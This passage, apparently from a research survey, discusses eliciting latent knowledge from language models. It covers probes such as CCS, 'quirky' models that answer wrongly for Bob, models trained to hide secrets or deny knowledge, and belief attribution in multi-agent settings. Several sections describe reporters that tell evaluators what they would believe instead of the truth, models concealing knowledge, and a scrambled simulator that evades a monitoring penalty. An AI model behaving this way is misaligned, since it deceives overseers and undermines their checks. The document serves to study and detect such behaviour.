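One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly than the patterns. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the shorter program.

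ARC rejects a training strategy as soon as someone describes one plausible case in which it fails. Examples like this one therefore show that a strategy can fail, but give little evidence of how often it would.

### Could better labels settle it?

A person could also produce labels by operating the vault, tampering with the camera on purpose and then labeling the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, so a reporter that simulates this observer will answer incorrectly, and training will penalize it. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, will answer correctly and fail only later, when the AI exploits a physical effect that no person knows about.

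AI assistants could teach people about such effects, but Christiano and colleagues answer that a predictor may learn things much more efficiently than assistants can explain them to people. Developers could also search for the model of the world that would let people predict the footage best, and have people adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a diamond, and then people could use it to label only the footage.

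Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this part of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, having an AI point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the result.

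Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove versions of both claims. They use causal diagrams of what the evaluator and the AI can each observe, and they call a system that gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Training may still produce one if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, an engineer labels code correctly but would miss subtle bugs in code written to fool her. A system that learns from her labels might predict either which code is correct or which code she would call correct.

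The title of Friedl and colleagues' paper slightly overstates their theorem. The theorem shows that training may go wrong if it doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems, but not how likely this is. It doesn't rule out a method that looks inside systems and favors honest ones, and Friedl and colleagues hope that other researchers will develop such methods.

### Could training penalise the human simulator?

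Developers could add a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator than on the direct translator. They could penalise computing time, for example, since the predictor has already done most of the direct translator's work. But if the training questions are easy, simulating a person takes a fixed amount of time, while translation may require combining information from a vast number of variables. Christiano and colleagues still consider a time penalty the most hopeful of the simple penalties, because harder training questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

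Another approach would penalize reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes later. This penalty can fail if a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. Once he controls the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, even though he may still steal it. A reporter can often answer sooner than an honest one by outputting "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so.

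A prize contest then brought in 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. One group bears directly on attribution because a human simulator must contain something like a model of a person. Developers could check whether the simulator's activations help another AI predict what people will believe, and penalise it if they do. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are so scrambled that no other system can use them. A network would be unlikely to learn this by accident, but a penalty on readable human simulators would reward it. The check would be more trustworthy if developers ran it only after training.

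### A truth probe that needs no labels

If human labels cause the trouble, one solution is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. The researchers write each question out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They record the activations for both texts and subtract the average of each group, so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves no longer stand out. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises

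loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Over ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth that had trained on most of the questions. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples mostly did not lower the other models' accuracy, so the evidence from this test of the main idea comes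 from one model.

### When the probe finds Alice

A probe that tracks a consistent person's opinions can also minimize the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same is true of any yes–no property of the questions. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever a character named Alice would say "yes", and the reverse whenever she would say "no", has zero loss regardless of how often she is wrong.

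They then checked what CCS finds in practice, mainly in Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. The task was to tell whether a film review is positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. It ended with "What do you think? I think it is" and one of the two labels. CCS and two other unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Probes trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment, so the model still represented it. An instruction-tuned model gave an equally clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

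In a last variant, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. It showed her sorting texts by topic, always correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The two other methods usually gave the right answer on all topics.

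It is less clear that any of these probes detect a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, when Alice states her opinion, the probe might only detect whether her word matches the label at the end of the prompt. That explanation doesn't fit the company examples, where she hasn't yet said anything about the text. But if Alice gives wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism, she may well know the right ones, and the probe would then have found what she says, which may differ from what she believes.

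Burns had suggested that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by adding a normalisation step to remove prominent but irrelevant features. This could well deal with "Banana" and "Shed". A human evaluator's opinion is harder to remove because it agrees with the truth on most questions, so removing it could easily remove part of the truth signal too.

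### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that can answer correctly but often don't. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but if it contains Bob, they make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

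The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe could fit the training data equally well by learning the right answer or by learning what the model was about to say, and only Bob's prompts could show which it had learned. In the hardest test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

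Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. On the hardest questions, a probe that follows Bob's answers scores 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scores 0.87. The table gives the share of this gap that each method recovered.

| Probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 75% |
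| Logistic regression on the question alone | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The best result, 75%, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. When the questions did not also get harder, the same method recovered 89%. Probes from the middle layers carried over best, while those from later layers, closer to the model's output, carried over less predictably. CCS did worst when it trained on everyone's questions without labels, which is its intended use.

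Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded how probe scores normally vary across layers on Alice's easy questions, and flagged prompts that departed from this pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, though the name in the prompt may account for some of this separation.

These results are the best evidence that training can favour the truth when another reporter fits the labels equally well, but they don't test a human simulator. A human simulator agrees with the labels on every easy question and is wrong only on hard ones. No character in these models fits that pattern, because Bob is also wrong about easy questions and Alice is right about hard ones. The fine-tuning also rewarded the models for giving true answers to hard questions, which developers cannot do when nobody knows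 the truth.

### Secrets, hidden goals and stronger evaluators

Much of the work since 2025 concerns models that conceal what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its activations. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model adapted its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender. The technique that performed best in all their settings starts the model's reply with a few fixed words and lets the model continue, without reading its activations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies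 such tests to censored models, which have already been trained to withhold information.

Other methods read or retrain the model itself. *MechELK* (2026) combines activation patching with probes and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to disclose what the first leaves out. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that models don't put into words.

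This is progress on lying, which is a different problem from human simulation. A model that keeps a secret withholds an answer, and researchers who planted the secret can check whether they have found it. A human simulator, without hiding anything, reports what a person would believe instead of what the model believes. A probe that is more accurate than a lying model's answers might still be reading what a well-informed person would believe, and so might the oracle probes on Noor's story.

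The same limit applies to newer unsupervised methods. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced an algorithm that does about as well as training on human labels at spotting common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness. The misconceptions test can separate truth from popular belief, but not from the conclusions of a careful evaluator, because somebody had to know the right answers to score it.

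*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) accepts that models learn to satisfy an evaluator and tries to make use of this. During training, developers tell the model how good the evaluator is, and they vary that quality. In deployment, they ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The original problem remains, since it is unclear whether a model can extrapolate from the evaluators in its training to one who is never wrong, but the method has the advantage of describing the evaluator in the prompt.

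### What the evidence on binding adds

None of these studies looked for binding IDs, ordering IDs or routers, so we can only infer how these mechanisms relate to the human simulator. Suppose a text says that Eve, a guard, has watched the footage and thinks the diamond is on its pedestal, when it is really in a thief's bag. If the model treats these locations like the colours of Anna's cup, a probe on the value slot could not distinguish the true location from the one Eve believes. A probe at the end of the question would detect whichever location the router had selected, so its result would depend on the wording of the prompt.

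Farquhar and colleagues found that the accuracy of their unsupervised probes on Chinchilla depended on the prompt. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt introduced a careful professor or asked for literal answers. A change of frame would explain this, but so would many other effects of a prompt.

If the model tags the holder of a belief, researchers could test whether a reporter depends on the tag. Add a second guard, Omar, who is inside the vault and sees the theft. The test would go as follows:

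1. Find the subspace that carries the two guards' tags, using questions about what each of them believes.
2. Swap the tags and confirm that the model's answer about Eve's belief changes from "pedestal" to "bag".
3. Make the same swap while the reporter answers whether the diamond is on its pedestal.

A direct translator should output "no" with or without the swap. A reporter that relies on Eve's belief should output "yes" before the swap and "no" after it, because it then retrieves what Omar saw.

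A changed answer would be strong evidence that the reporter reads somebody's belief. An unchanged answer would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the reporter might have read Eve's conclusion at a layer before the swap, or it might compute what a person would think from the footage without using the model's representation of Eve. And if developers trained the reporter to pass the test, they might get a version of ARC's scrambled human simulator.

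The harder difficulty is that the text names Eve but doesn't mention the people who label training data. Every tag researchers have found so far belongs to something the text mentions. An ordering ID such as "second character" requires a character with a place in the order, and an evaluator who never appears in the prompt has no token to carry one. The model would also have little use for a tag, since tags keep several holders apart and a reporter in training has only one evaluator to satisfy. Training could instead build the evaluator's habits of inference into the reporter's weights, just as fine-tuning can teach a model a claim without its source.

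Her view might even be part of what the model treats as reality. Any attentive reader would believe what the narrator says about Anna's cup, so experiments on such texts cannot show whether the reality router selects what is true or what a sensible reader would believe, which differ in the case of the hidden theft.

A variation on the quirky models could test this. Researchers would train a model to represent a character, Eve, who is right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones. They would train a reporter on her answers to the easy questions, with her name in only half of the prompts. If the reporter repeats her mistakes on the hard questions, the researchers could locate her tag in the prompts that name her and delete that subspace in all the prompts. If the deletion corrected the reporter only on prompts that name Eve, the unnamed evaluator would not depend on that tag, and a monitor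 built to detect the tag would miss her.

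## Many agents: where attribution breaks down

Most experiments on belief involve only one or two agents. A meeting transcript may involve a dozen, and a model can misreport one person's view for several reasons. Suppose Anna thinks the cup is blue and Dana thinks it is purple. Ben watched Carla paint it red and left before she repainted it green. The table shows how a model might go wrong when asked what colour Ben thinks the cup is.

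| Cause of the error | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The model retrieves nothing useful about Ben | "unknown", or a colour not in the text |
| It gives Ben another person's colour (a swap) | blue or purple |
| It drifts to reality or to the latest mention | green |
| It fails to infer Ben's belief from what he saw | "unknown" or green |

Green is both the real colour and the latest one, so if a model answered "green" here, we couldn't tell which of the two led to its answer. A good test has to use a different colour for each.

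### Wrong answers with the right binding inside

A model can answer wrongly without having lost the binding. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read lists of eight entities with one obligation each, followed by 64 random tokens and a prompt for one entity's obligation. The pairs changed every time, so the models could not know them from training. Accuracy ranged from 11% for Pythia-410M to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

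The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token and tested it on texts the model had answered incorrectly. In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe identified the right obligation about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight at random. Allowing for lucky guesses, it recovered the right binding in roughly a quarter of the errors. Its output also tended to change correctly when only the entity in the question changed, so it was not just detecting which words were in the list.

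In a second experiment, with six pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the activation away from the obligation the model was about to name and towards the one the probe had read. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The scoring considered only the six listed obligations, so every error was a swap. In many of these swaps, the model evidently still had information about the right pair. But pushing towards a word makes that word more likely whether or not the model has bound it to anything, so the improvement mainly confirms that the probe was often right when the model was wrong.

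The probe did much worse when a later instruction overwrote an obligation, or when an obligation applied only within a stated part of the text. Its accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's errors was 31% and 28% respectively, close to guessing. Beliefs also hold only within limits (the cup is blue only according to Anna), so a method that recovers a lost fact may fail to recover a lost belief. This failure may depend on the model and the text, though, since Guo and colleagues could read updated preferences from a model that was answering with old ones.

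### The right tool and the wrong Alex

A model can also attach every fact to the right person and then choose the wrong person. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied this in agents, which are models that use tools such as email and calendars. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the contacts include more than one Alex. The agents chose the right tool every time, but under the four methods that required them to act, they used it on the wrong person, document or event in 24% to 26% of runs.

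These figures overstate how often the agents confused one entity with another. In about 8% of runs, the task didn't contain enough information to identify the target, so any action counted as an error. Most of the other errors came from calendar tasks with several plausible events, where the agents were wrong at least 90% of the time. When entities shared a name, the agents were wrong 20% of the time. Near-duplicate records and multiple document versions caused no errors.

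Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested a rule that lets an agent act only if the best candidate scores well and clearly beats the second best:

s(best) > τ and s(best) − s(second) > δ

Here s measures how well a candidate fits the request, and τ and δ are thresholds. In the experiment, the models were prompted to compare candidates this way. The agents stopped acting on the wrong entity, but task completion fell from 74% to 32% because they also declined to act in many cases where the right target could be worked out.

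In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, the country distinguished the two Carols. But a user who says only "Alex" may give the model no way to tell which of the two Alexes is meant, even if it has correctly bound each one to his own facts.

### Several users in one history

*Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces SpeakerBind, a benchmark in which two to ten users talk separately to the same assistant. The benchmark combines their sessions into one history, which averages 138 to 187 turns depending on the task. Users discuss the same topics but report different facts, so "What hobbies did I practice?" has a different answer for each. Some questions are about how a user's situation changed over time. Other users share some of the same values, so no single value is enough to identify the right history.

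The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B with text labels for the speakers and with "speaker handles", vectors computed from each speaker's voice that replace the labels.

| Information about speakers | Collect a user's facts | Follow a user's changes | Link a goal to a later action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text labels | 57% | 80% | 79% | 72% |
| Speaker handles | 53% | 80% | 79% | 70% |
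| None | 0% | 25% | 47% | 24% |
| Handles, with the relevant turns given to other users | 0% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

The last row shows that the model relied heavily on who had spoken. When the handles assigned the relevant turns to other users, it almost never gave the original user's answer.

Even with perfect labels showing who said what, the model answered 28% of the questions incorrectly. Collecting all of one user's facts was the hardest task. The model could fail by omitting a fact or by including another user's, and Xu and colleagues do not separate these errors. Omissions would resemble CodeLlama's difficulty in naming both objects in a box. Xu and colleagues also average over all group sizes, so their results do not show whether the questions are harder with ten users than with two.

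*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in simulated conversations with either two to three or four to seven participants. Capable agents consistently did worse with the larger groups, and the best score in the whole benchmark was 65%. Scores would fall with group size even if attribution did not get worse, because a session counts as a success only if the agent meets every participant's goals and respects everyone's privacy. An agent that independently succeeds with each participant 95% of the time would satisfy all of them in 86% of groups of three but only 74% of groups of six.

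When Lin and colleagues separated overlapping speech for one weaker model and gave it cues about the speaker and meaning of each turn, its success rate rose from 19% to 31%. Better information about speakers may have helped, but most sessions still failed.

### Attribution lost in memory

Assistants with long histories often use a separate memory system, which stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves them later. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on simulated workplace chats. The best system answered 46% of questions correctly, while a simple keyword search answered 43%. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system had failed to answer.

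Existing memory systems resolve conflicting statements by overwriting older ones. This suits a single user who changes her mind, but in a group it can delete Anna's opinion because Ben disagrees with her. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes how a memory system can also confuse the person who said something with the person it concerns, and how a summary can present a minority's opinion as the group's consensus. In all these cases, the holder is already missing from what the model reads, so even perfect binding inside the model could not restore the attribution.

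### Sixteen stated values without a swap

When the text is short and states every value, capable models do much better. Steele and colleagues gave models up to eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. GPT-4.1, Llama-70B and models from the Claude and Gemini families reported all 16 colours correctly.

The researchers then replaced the stated colours in the painting with a rule from which the models had to derive them. With eight objects, the stronger models scored 90% to 100% on the derived colours, but Llama-8B scored 31%. Smaller models often kept stated values apart but failed to derive new ones. A low score on a belief test with many characters may therefore reflect weak inference rather than confusion about who holds which belief.

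Another test placed a single object in up to four contexts, with a different colour in each. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed between about 85% and 95% with no steady decline, and Falcon3-3B's stayed moderate. Pythia-2.8b was at chance even with the fewest contexts, so adding more could hardly lower its accuracy.

These results do not show that contexts are easier to keep apart than entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by position weakens in the middle of a list as the list grows, but a test with four contexts has only two in the middle. The test with 16 colours has many objects but only two contexts, so a model could pass it with one router for reality and another for the painting. Giving eight people different opinions about one cup would test whether the model can keep many holders apart.

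### Drift to reality and to the latest mention

Some of the clearest errors in attributing beliefs occur with only one or two agents. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that had to say what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned only the believed colour. When the text also mentioned the real colour, the model tended to give that instead and scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two.

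The order of events or locations in a text can have a similar effect. In the test with two painters, Pythia-2.8b mostly gave the latest colour, and its accuracy halved when the painter the character could see went first. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on second-order questions about colours but 57% to 65% when the story was about a moved object. Its accuracy on these moved-object stories differed by 60 to 70 percentage points depending on which location the text mentioned first. *Belief-reality separation* treats this as guessing by position. Models with 70 billion parameters or more made no errors on either kind of story.

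Drift to reality resembles the egocentric interference described in *Mechanist*, although there the competing answer comes from the model's training rather than the text. Adding more people might make this worse, but a model can lose track of whose view it should report even when there are only a few.

### Long chains of inferred beliefs

The hardest current tests combine inference with several people's perspectives. The questions from You et al. name one to five people, and each level of belief depends on a different event. The table shows accuracy without extended reasoning.

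| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

The small rise from fourth to fifth order in the first two models may come from the design of the stories. The event that determines the answer to a fifth-order question tends to come early in the story, so a model that simply names an early location may be right.

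Older benchmarks make deep chains look easier than they are. You et al. found that only 36% of the second-order location questions they checked in ToMi, and 7% of those in ExploreToM, depend on two different events. In the others, the people often watched the same event together, or nothing relevant happened between the moments when their knowledge diverged.

Many wrong answers give a real belief from the story but attribute it to the wrong perspective. When Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B failed second-order questions, they mostly gave the last-named person's own belief. Asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, for example, a model would say where Ben thinks it is. This is a kind of swap, but the wrong value is the answer to a simpler question about the same people, not the value of a neighbour in a list.

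The answer format can also make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy across the written stories rose from 34% to 92% when it could choose from seven options, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55% to 58%. Opus may have worked out more than its open answers showed, but it may also have eliminated unlikely options. Tests on the two open-weight models are consistent with elimination, since their correct answers depended less on the paragraph that settled the question when they had options to choose from.

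You et al. then separated reading the story from answering the question. Their method, HopTrace, uses a model to turn each story into a record of who saw each event and who knew that others had seen it. An ordinary program then works through the chain of people. Average accuracy across all five orders was 77%, compared with 55% when the models reasoned step by step in writing. At fifth order, it was 81%, compared with 35%.

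When the researchers replaced the ordered records with plain lists of who was involved, accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points. A model therefore has to represent who knows about whom, as well as tag each witness to an event. On a subset of 90 questions, the program scored 73% with records written by models and 100% with correct ones. Its errors on that subset came from how the models had recorded the story. A model that answers directly can also fail when it selects which perspective to report.

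### Do these errors resemble those of entity binding?

If language models link beliefs to people with the same mechanism they use to link attributes to entities, a model that reads many people's opinions about a cup should sometimes attribute to one person the opinion of someone mentioned nearby. Models already make this kind of mistake with items in the middle of a long list.

None of these studies of speakers and beliefs reports whether wrong answers came from neighbours, so we can't make the most direct comparison. SpeakerBind shows that the model uses speaker identity to retrieve facts, which we would expect if it used the same mechanism for speakers and entities, but a separate mechanism for speakers could produce the same scores. The sixteen colours kept without a swap are equally inconclusive, because models can also be highly accurate on plain entity binding when several retrieval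 mechanisms lead to the same answer.

The errors with the clearest pattern tend to be confusions between perspectives rather than between list positions. Models give the real colour when asked for the believed one, or one person's belief when asked for a belief about that belief. This suggests that they select the wrong perspective. It does not show that holders and attributes have separate tags, because questions about attributes involve only one perspective and so can't produce this kind of error.

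No published study appears to have located the mechanism that keeps many people's conflicting beliefs about the same thing apart. Prakash et al. ran swaps with three characters, but only in stories that did not say who could see whom. You et al. asked questions naming up to five people, but did not look for ordering IDs or routers. Bogdan and Lindsey used eight characters, but gave them traits rather than conflicting beliefs.

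Gur-Arieh and colleagues' swaps could be adapted for this purpose. Researchers would give a model 20 people's opinions about the colour of one cup and, separately, the colours of their hats. They would then insert an activation that points to the tenth person in each list. If position is equally vague for beliefs and hats, the wrong answers should spread over the ninth and eleventh people in much the same way in both lists. The cup's real colour should differ from all 20 opinions, so that the researchers can tell whether a wrong answer gives the real colour or a neighbour's opinion.
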